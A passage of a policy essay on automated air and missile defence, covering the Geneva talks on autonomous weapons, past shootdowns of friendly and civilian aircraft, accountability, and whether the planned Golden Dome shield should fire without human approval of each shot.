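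These rules assume that people plan and decide on attacks, though none of them mentions a human in the loop. A commander who activates a system without knowing roughly what it will fire at would therefore have trouble complying with any of them.

### Where the talks in Geneva stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most states wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but decisions required consensus among its 128 parties. The parties agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian.

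In that account, Russian objections were to blame. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also name the United States. Either government alone could have blocked the stronger mandate.

The mandate leaves states to negotiate the standard of human control, and any exemption for missile defence, during drafting. The working text that government experts were discussing in 2025 called for human judgement and control suited to the context. Such wording would make an exemption less necessary, because states could argue that a veto, or a mode chosen beforehand, is enough when a ship is under missile attack. It would also let each state judge its own context.

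The main positions differ less over air defence than the public debate suggests, since all of them could allow a Phalanx gun to operate in automatic mode. The United States asks for appropriate human judgement and opposes a binding treaty. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the United Kingdom's 2024 rules on military AI use the phrase "appropriate human oversight", while a related policy uses "meaningful human control". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care and for clear human responsibility.

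Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons. It would ban those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. For the rest, it recommends limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and situations of use, as well as a supervisor who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time. A ship's gun firing at missiles in open water comes close to meeting these recommendations, but an automatic Patriot battery firing at silent aircraft near an air route does not, because some of those aircraft are civilian.

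Austria is one of the seven states that led the push to negotiate a treaty within a year. It favours prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot be used under meaningful human control and regulating the others. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), dozens of states are interested in a treaty along these lines, which would also ban systems that target people. Whether Austria's approach would outlaw an existing air-defence system depends on the definition of "meaningful", which governments have not agreed on.

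### Has air defence lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts, who studied 28 air-defence systems, think that practice has already defined the human role, but poorly. In their view, armed forces automated these systems step by step over decades and gave little public thought to the tasks left to humans. Operators ended up with a small but very demanding role, which governments came to treat as appropriate because it was normal.

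They hold that real control over a particular shot requires a functional understanding of how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, a situational understanding of what is happening around it, and the capacity to question its output. The shootdowns give an idea of what happens when each of these is missing. The tactical director in 2003 did not understand what the system would do when a launcher came to ready. On the *Gettysburg*, the crew did not know which friendly jets were returning. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol and had very little time and no other evidence with which to question it.

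The claim about norms is harder to establish. A catalogue of 28 systems that states have built cannot show that building them changed anyone's view of what is acceptable. The American exemption is better evidence, because the conditions the Pentagon wrote in 2012 describe weapons the Navy had already used for some 30 years. Still, officials may have judged those weapons acceptable on their merits. If habit lowered the standard, we would expect governments to extend the same limited supervision to new targets without much argument, whereas we would expect them to resist if they had made a considered exception for missiles. The 2023 directive is slight evidence for habit, since it widened the exemption to networked defence and the protection of uncrewed vehicles, but it kept the senior review for nearly everything else.

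Defenders of these systems reply that the targets are mostly missiles, rockets and drones with nobody aboard. This is true of the intended targets and is the best reason for treating air defence differently from weapons that target people. But in the best-known cases of mistaken engagement, the systems hit aircraft with people aboard. The defenders' argument is therefore sound only where such a mistake is unlikely, as with a mortar round, which almost nothing else resembles on radar. A cruise missile can look like a returning jet.

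Human judgement also has a place when commanders confine automatic fire to a particular zone and period, provided someone keeps those limits up to date. In 2003, Patriot's criteria were too broad, covering missiles from all over the world when the crews were facing only Iraq's.

The reply with the most force is that refusing to automate also kills people. Suppose 50 missiles attack a base. An automatic defence stops 45 and one that waits for approval stops 35, and each missile that gets through kills two people. Automatic fire saves 20 lives. It loses that advantage if it adds more than a 10 per cent chance of shooting down an airliner with 200 people aboard. Against missiles in closed airspace the added chance may be close to zero, and then a demand for careful approval of every shot is very hard to defend. (The law doesn't treat the two groups of dead as interchangeable, since soldiers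 on the base are lawful targets for the enemy and the passengers are nobody's.)

Bode and Watts's three conditions are easier to defend against these replies if they apply to the commander who sets the mode as well as to the operator at the console. The commander can question the machine the day before, which nobody can do properly in seven seconds.

### Who answers for a decision made in seconds?

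An operator who makes an honest mistake is rarely criminally liable. War crimes generally require intent, or at least recklessness, and a crew that believes a jet is a missile has neither. Superiors are hard to prosecute too, because command responsibility requires that subordinates committed a crime the commander failed to prevent or punish.

It is easier to obtain compensation from a state than to hold an individual responsible. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting liability. Such payments don't depend on finding which sailor misread which number, but they also put little pressure on whoever designed the display.

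Armed forces can discipline people, but the results have been uneven. The Navy replaced the captain of the *Gettysburg*, but the authorities disciplined nobody for the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003. In 2023 an Iranian court convicted ten people over Flight 752 and gave the longest sentence to the commander of the launcher, who had fired without permission. The case for individual blame is stronger there than in the other shootdowns, though blaming the commander leaves out whoever kept the airport open.

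Under Directive 3000.09, those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must all use appropriate care. This duty covers the right people, but the directive doesn't set out how much responsibility each of them bears. A reasonable way to divide it is to ask who last had both the information and the time to prevent the mistake. For the Tornado, that was probably whoever approved the missile criteria or sent the battery out without its communications equipment. For Flight 655, it was partly the officers who stood beside consoles showing the correct altitude and had minutes to read them. An operator who has only seconds to decide should be held responsible for little beyond ignoring an order or a clear warning.

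A fault made months earlier may have passed through a dozen offices, each with a small share in it, so investigators need a record of who set the mode, who wrote the rule and what the screen showed. Fogarty could correct the *Vincennes* crew's account only because the ship had kept its data tapes. The directive requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, but programmes may not all deliver them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use.

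## Should missile shields fire without approval of each shot?

The United States is building Golden Dome, a missile shield for the whole country that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Officials say the human role would be smaller in faster attacks. One command system would direct interceptors in orbit, missile fields on the ground and batteries among civil air traffic, so any rule about human approval must either suit all three or vary between them.

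Stone (2025), in *Exclusive-Pentagon Golden Dome to have 4-layer defense system, slides show*, describes one layer in space and three on land. The last two land layers overlap, so the table combines them:

| Layer | Planned weapons | Time to decide | What a wrong shot might hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Interceptors on satellites | Seconds, against a missile whose engines are still burning | A space launch or a missile test |
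| Upper | Next Generation Interceptor, THAAD, Aegis | Minutes | Mostly decoys and debris |
| Lower and limited-area | Patriot, a new common launcher, possibly lasers | Seconds to minutes | Airliners and friendly jets |

The 2025 plan included 11 short-range batteries across the continental United States, Alaska and Hawaii. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since set out two stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Pentagon wants to link existing systems by 2028 to defend against an attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. New technologies would follow by 2035. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that does everything Trump ordered.

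### A dial for automation

Golden Dome's first priority for 2026 was command and control. Guetlein called it a "glue layer" on top of the systems that already run each weapon, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027* (2026). The first large tests checked this software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). There seems to be no public figure for how often the software produced false tracks. Guetlein has defended the programme's secrecy as protection against adversaries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. Because of this secrecy, outsiders have to judge the human role mainly from what officials say.

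In August 2026 Guetlein said operators would be able to choose the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated" (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*, 2026). AI would combine the sensor data, pick the best weapon for each threat and help judge the result. On 14 September he said that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can move towards more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, reply in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026) that this leaves undecided who changes the level of automation.

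Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, had described a more modest role for AI in Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026). AI would sort large amounts of data and "rapidly present options to decision-makers". That role fits a system set for human control, but on a fully automatic setting nobody would choose among the options.

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, thinks human approval of each shot is useless against a major power. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025), she ruled out a man in, on, under or over the loop, then said, "There's not going to be a man." She wants "distributed, decentralized and fully autonomous command and control", with data formatted for machines and no central room where someone can watch the whole battle.

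The case for delegating the decision to fire rests on three premises:

1. The time available is shorter than a person needs.
2. There are more targets than operators can judge.
3. A warhead that gets through does far more harm than a wasted interceptor.

### Is there really no time?

Porter supports the first premise with a calculation about one interceptor chasing one hypersonic missile. In it, less than about seven seconds pass between the last update the interceptor receives and the moment its own seeker has to find the target. Guidance at the end of the flight must therefore be automatic, as it already is for a PAC-3 missile, but a person could still have approved the launch, which happens before those seconds begin.

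Her point about communications is stronger. In a war with a country like China, she expects GPS to fail, communication links to break and the enemy to feed false data to the sensors. A battery that can't reach headquarters would have to rely on permission given beforehand, which is already a form of delegation.

The first premise holds best for the space layer. An interceptor in orbit must reach the missile in the few minutes that its engines burn. Within that time, someone or something has to detect the launch, recognise a threat and decide to intercept, as Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation points out in Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*. More interceptors can give a person time to decide, but they are expensive. The CBO estimates that stopping ten intercontinental missiles launched nearly together would take about 7,800 interceptor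 satellites. The American Physical Society separately calculated that allowing 30 seconds for a decision more than doubled the number of interceptors needed against solid-fuel missiles.

The premise that there is too little time to approve each shot is weak for the upper layer, because a warhead from another continent coasts for 20 minutes or more. Porter objects that planners can't assume 20 minutes per missile when many arrive together. But warheads launched together also coast together, so operators still have minutes to consider each one and run short of attention rather than time.

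### Are there more targets than operators?

Recent large raids don't show that human approval was the bottleneck. On the night of 6–7 September 2025, Ukraine's air force counted 810 Russian drones and decoys and 13 missiles. It reported stopping 747 of the drones, or 92 per cent, and four of the missiles. One person judging 810 drones at 20 seconds each would need four and a half hours, which is not much when divided among a country's many crews. People also do much of the work of stopping drones directly, with guns, jammers and small interceptor drones. A far larger share of the missiles got through, although there were only 13, so the number of targets can't fully explain why some weapons weren't stopped.

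Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel in 12 days in June 2025, an average of 46 a day, though they came in bursts. Israel's defence ministry reported a success rate of 86 per cent. A crew member of Arrow, one of the main defences against such missiles, told Ynet that people take part in every decision. Human approval therefore seems compatible with a fairly good defence against dozens of missiles at a time. The success rate doesn't show whether a faster system would have stopped more missiles, because interceptors also miss for reasons other than delay.

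Also in June 2025, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American-run base in Qatar. President Trump said that the defenders shot down 13 of 14 missiles and let one go because it was no threat, but the Pentagon later confirmed that a missile had hit the base. With a few minutes' warning, even a small crew can consider each of 14 missiles. The 2026 war with Iran brought further raids on Israel and the Gulf states, but Israel has withheld its interception rates, so the 2025 attacks remain the better guide.

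In a nuclear attack by a major power, Gopalaswamy and Dant expect hundreds of detectable launches, many within reach of several interceptors, with "no time for a human decision on each shot". They are probably right. However, Scientific American reports that even the constellation of thousands in the CBO's estimate would not be built to stop a large Russian or Chinese strike. The second premise is therefore most convincing for an attack that the space layer would mostly fail to stop. In a smaller attack of ten missiles, five operators would have two each, and time would be the only problem.

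The Army's plans could make the second premise truer than necessary. Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025) reports that Major General Frank Lozano, who was in charge of buying the Army's missiles, wanted AI-assisted fire control and "minimal manning" of the centres that run engagements. Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) reports that he also proposed keeping missiles in containers or in the ground, where remote operation could replace launcher crews of two or three soldiers.

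Removing the crew from a launcher reduces staffing without changing who decides to fire, but removing people from the engagement centre does change who decides. Four operators who each need 20 seconds per track can judge 24 tracks in two minutes, while one can judge six. If the Army cuts the centre's crew from four to one, the remaining operator can't judge every missile in a raid of 20 in that time.

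Lozano saw another difficulty in bringing decision-makers up to date after AI had been keeping watch for them. He also said in October 2025 that the technology was not ready, because language models could not yet reason about space or follow a battle in real time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but that does not help a person who has just turned from another task to catch up. In the near term, he expected people to remain involved, but with fewer of them spending less time on each decision.

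These cuts are partly meant to save money. Holmes said autonomy would lower running costs by reducing crews. That may be a good reason to cut crews, but it is unrelated to missile speed. Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor with a stake in the programme, told Defense One (2025) that AI could move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" while keeping them in charge of firing. However, a single supervisor formally in charge of a dozen launchers may have very little chance to control their firing. The U.S. Space Force's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (2026) describes an experiment with the opposite emphasis, in which AI handled the heavy data processing so that human operators could decide faster.

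### What a wasted interceptor costs

Taken alone, the third premise is hard to deny, but it considers only the interceptor's price. If an interceptor costs $20 million and a warhead could do $200 billion of damage, firing is worthwhile at odds of one in 10,000, even without counting deaths. During an attack, however, the greater loss from firing is that the interceptor can no longer be used to stop another warhead.

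Suppose an attack has 10 warheads and 90 decoys, and the defence has 40 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of a hit. If the defence can't tell the objects apart and fires one interceptor at each of 40 objects, it will stop about three warheads on average. If its sensors can rule out 80 of the decoys, it can fire two interceptors at each of the remaining 20 objects and stop more than nine warheads on average. *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026) warned senators about decoys and about the economics of using a few multi-million-dollar interceptors against many cheaper weapons.

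This is a stronger argument against firing early than against automation. A person who sees the same sensor data is unlikely to spot a decoy that the software has missed. People contribute more by setting policy beforehand, such as how many interceptors to hold back for a second wave.

An automatic defence has one extra weakness here. An enemy who learns its firing rule could launch cheap rockets that look just dangerous enough to trigger it, emptying the launchers before the real attack. A crew might notice that it was firing at nothing important, but only if someone was watching the stock of missiles as well as the tracks.

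The premise also leaves out mistaken shots that do more than waste an interceptor. Such a shot could bring down an airliner or a crewed rocket, or start a war.

### Launches and aircraft that look like an attack

In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. In 1995 Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin before it became clear that the rocket was no threat. In both cases the danger was retaliation, not a defensive shot, and people had minutes to think. Still, Petrov's expectation came from his knowledge of strategy, which the satellites could not have provided.

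More than 300 orbital launches took place worldwide in 2025. If software mistook one launch in 10,000 for an attack, the chance of at least one mistake in ten years at that launch rate would be about 26 per cent. Governments announce most launches to keep ships and aircraft away, so a programmer could exempt announced launches from known sites, but an attacker could then announce a launch as cover. Gopalaswamy and Dant raise the related case of a track that might be a launch or a debris event.

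Missile tests are harder still because the computer can correctly identify a North Korean solid-fuel missile but cannot determine in the first minute whether the launch is a test. Shooting it down would be as much a political decision as a technical one. A president might want to make that decision, and probably would not want to be told only after the missile had been shot down.

Nearer the ground, the problem is civil air traffic. The FAA handles about 44,000 flights a day, or 16 million a year. If the batteries' radars detected a tenth of those flights and the software mistook one in a million of them for a cruise missile, it would make between one and two such mistakes a year. In a war, friendly fighters would also be at risk. The American aircraft lost over Kuwait in 2026 were probably shot down by a fighter pilot, which suggests that human control doesn't guarantee their safety either.

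Porter's argument has a similar problem. She asks how anyone will trust fused data that is noisy and probably contains enemy deception, but software that fires on that data faces the same question. Removing people speeds up the response but doesn't make the tracks more reliable. She would answer that a person looking at the same bad data adds only delay, and against a hypersonic missile she is probably right. A person helps mainly when there is other evidence, such as a phone call, a launch notice or the absence of any crisis.

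### Could an automatic shield start a war?

If one nuclear power fired interceptors by mistake, another could take them for the start of a larger attack. If interceptors left orbit and dived towards a Russian or Chinese launch site, officers there would have minutes to decide whether the objects were defensive, and their own warning systems might be just as automated. Samson calls putting interceptors in orbit "crossing a red line" and expects others to follow. If two countries had such constellations, each system could classify the other's response as an attack.

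A serious argument for automatic firing is that it protects human control over the much graver decision of whether to retaliate. Guetlein told senators that the shield would "expand decision space". A president who trusts it doesn't have to order retaliation before the first warhead lands, and can wait to find out who fired and why. The argument depends on the shield working well enough for a president to rely on it, which nobody has demonstrated for an attack of any size. It also applies more to interceptors over the United States than to those that would fire over another country's territory.

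### Who moves the dial?

Guetlein's dial fits the earlier comparison of approval and veto. In peacetime, nearly every suspicious launch is a test or a satellite going up, so requiring approval is better. Once a hundred missiles are confirmed to be incoming, most new ballistic tracks are probably attacking missiles too, and automatic fire is easier to justify.

Guetlein ties the level of automation to the speed of the battle, but speed is only one factor. A battle can get faster because more enemy missiles are coming, or because forty friendly jets have just taken off to meet them. More automation is reasonable in the first case, but in the second it would make a repeat of the 2003 shootdowns more likely.

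The dial also fits badly with the programme's priorities. Golden Dome's first stage is supposed to stop a surprise strike on the country's leaders. Such a strike would come in peacetime, when the dial is set to "100% human-in-the-loop". Someone would then have to turn it within minutes, and if only the president or the defence secretary can do so, the missile may be aimed at the person whose permission the system needs. Delegating that authority in advance or letting the software change the setting would make human control in peacetime weaker than "100% human-in-the-loop" suggests.

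Northern Command's Joint Task Force Gold will operate Golden Dome, according to *Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say* (Vergun, 2026). The task force's commander is a plausible person to choose its mode, but officials don't seem to have said publicly who will. Changing modes during a crisis is itself dangerous. The accidental Patriot launch in 2003 came from confusion over the mode of a single battalion, and Golden Dome would have many kinds of weapon, perhaps each with its own mode.

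Gopalaswamy and Dant want officials to write the rules and exercise them long before anyone needs them. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, whose sirens can sound within seconds of a radar detection without a human decision. The comparison is useful but limited, because Israel has tested those rules against thousands of real rockets, and nobody will have that many real launches to test an interceptor in orbit. A false shot also can't be undone, whereas a false siren sends people to a shelter for ten minutes. Gopalaswamy and Dant also searched the programme's contract awards for the rule that connects sensors to weapons, or a test that proves it, and found neither.

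### Designs between approval and full automation

A shield doesn't need the same rule for every target. Four intermediate designs answer different objections:

| Design | Objections it meets | Objections it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire against ballistic tracks only | Airliners and friendly jets | Space launches, missile tests, decoys, false ballistic tracks |
| One approval for a whole raid | Escalation, an isolated false alarm, too few operators | A friendly aircraft or false track within the raid |
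| Automatic fire with a timed veto | Obvious mistakes, a slow or absent operator | Large raids, mistakes that take longer to spot |
| Separate rules for crewed and uncrewed targets | Airliners, friendly jets, crewed space launches | Missile tests, decoys, aircraft the computer has misidentified |

**Automatic fire against ballistic tracks** is the easiest design to justify once a warhead is coasting or falling, because almost nothing else moves that way. It works less well in the first minute of flight, when a satellite launcher climbs much like a missile. It also depends on the track being real, and the track was false when Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003.

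**Approval of a whole raid** lets a senior officer decide once whether an attack is under way, without judging each missile. Petrov made this kind of judgement. If the decision takes 30 seconds, it takes no longer for a hundred missiles than for ten, whereas four operators approving a hundred missiles individually, at 20 seconds each, would need more than eight minutes. But the approval covers everything the computer has included in the raid. If 60 tracks appear and two are airliners, one approval allows fire at both, unless it is limited to ballistic tracks.

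With **a timed veto**, the computer announces a shot and fires at the last useful moment unless someone objects. This gives the operator as long as possible to object, but leaves no time to fire one interceptor, check the result and fire again (shoot-look-shoot). The defence must therefore launch two interceptors at once or accept a larger risk of a miss. The veto is also less effective in larger raids, because any shot the operator has no time to examine goes ahead by default.

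**Separate rules for crewed and uncrewed targets** best reflect the moral stakes, since nobody dies when an interceptor hits a drone by mistake. But they depend on the computer telling the two apart, and Patriot's misidentified the Tornado in 2003. A cautious version would require approval for every shot unless there was positive evidence that the target was uncrewed, such as a ballistic arc. Shots at low-flying cruise missiles would then need approval, and some missiles would get through. That risk is probably worth accepting near an air route in peacetime. In a war, the government could close the airspace and drop the requirement.

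The designs also work in combination. An officer could approve firing on a raid, which would allow automatic fire at ballistic tracks for ten minutes, while anything that might be an aircraft would still need its own approval. This would meet most of the objections to automatic fire in the upper and lower layers. It would not solve the problem in the space layer, where even one approval uses up much of the time an interceptor has to reach a fast-burning missile. There, the government would have to buy many more interceptors, accept that some missiles will get through, or let weapons in orbit fire at launches that no person has assessed. The last option seems the hardest to justify while the other two layers can still try to intercept the warhead.

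None of these designs specifies which places the shield protects when interceptors run short. The Space Review argues that battle management at machine speed will contain rules for allocating them "whether or not they are debated". Valuing a missile field at twice a city of half a million people would be a political choice, and engineers may already be making such choices as they write the software.

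Choices about automation in Golden Dome may also affect American forces overseas, because its command system could spread to them, according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control*. Patriot inherited its automatic logic from Safeguard in a similar way. An automatic setting that is reasonable for warheads over Alaska would need a new review before being used over Kuwait.
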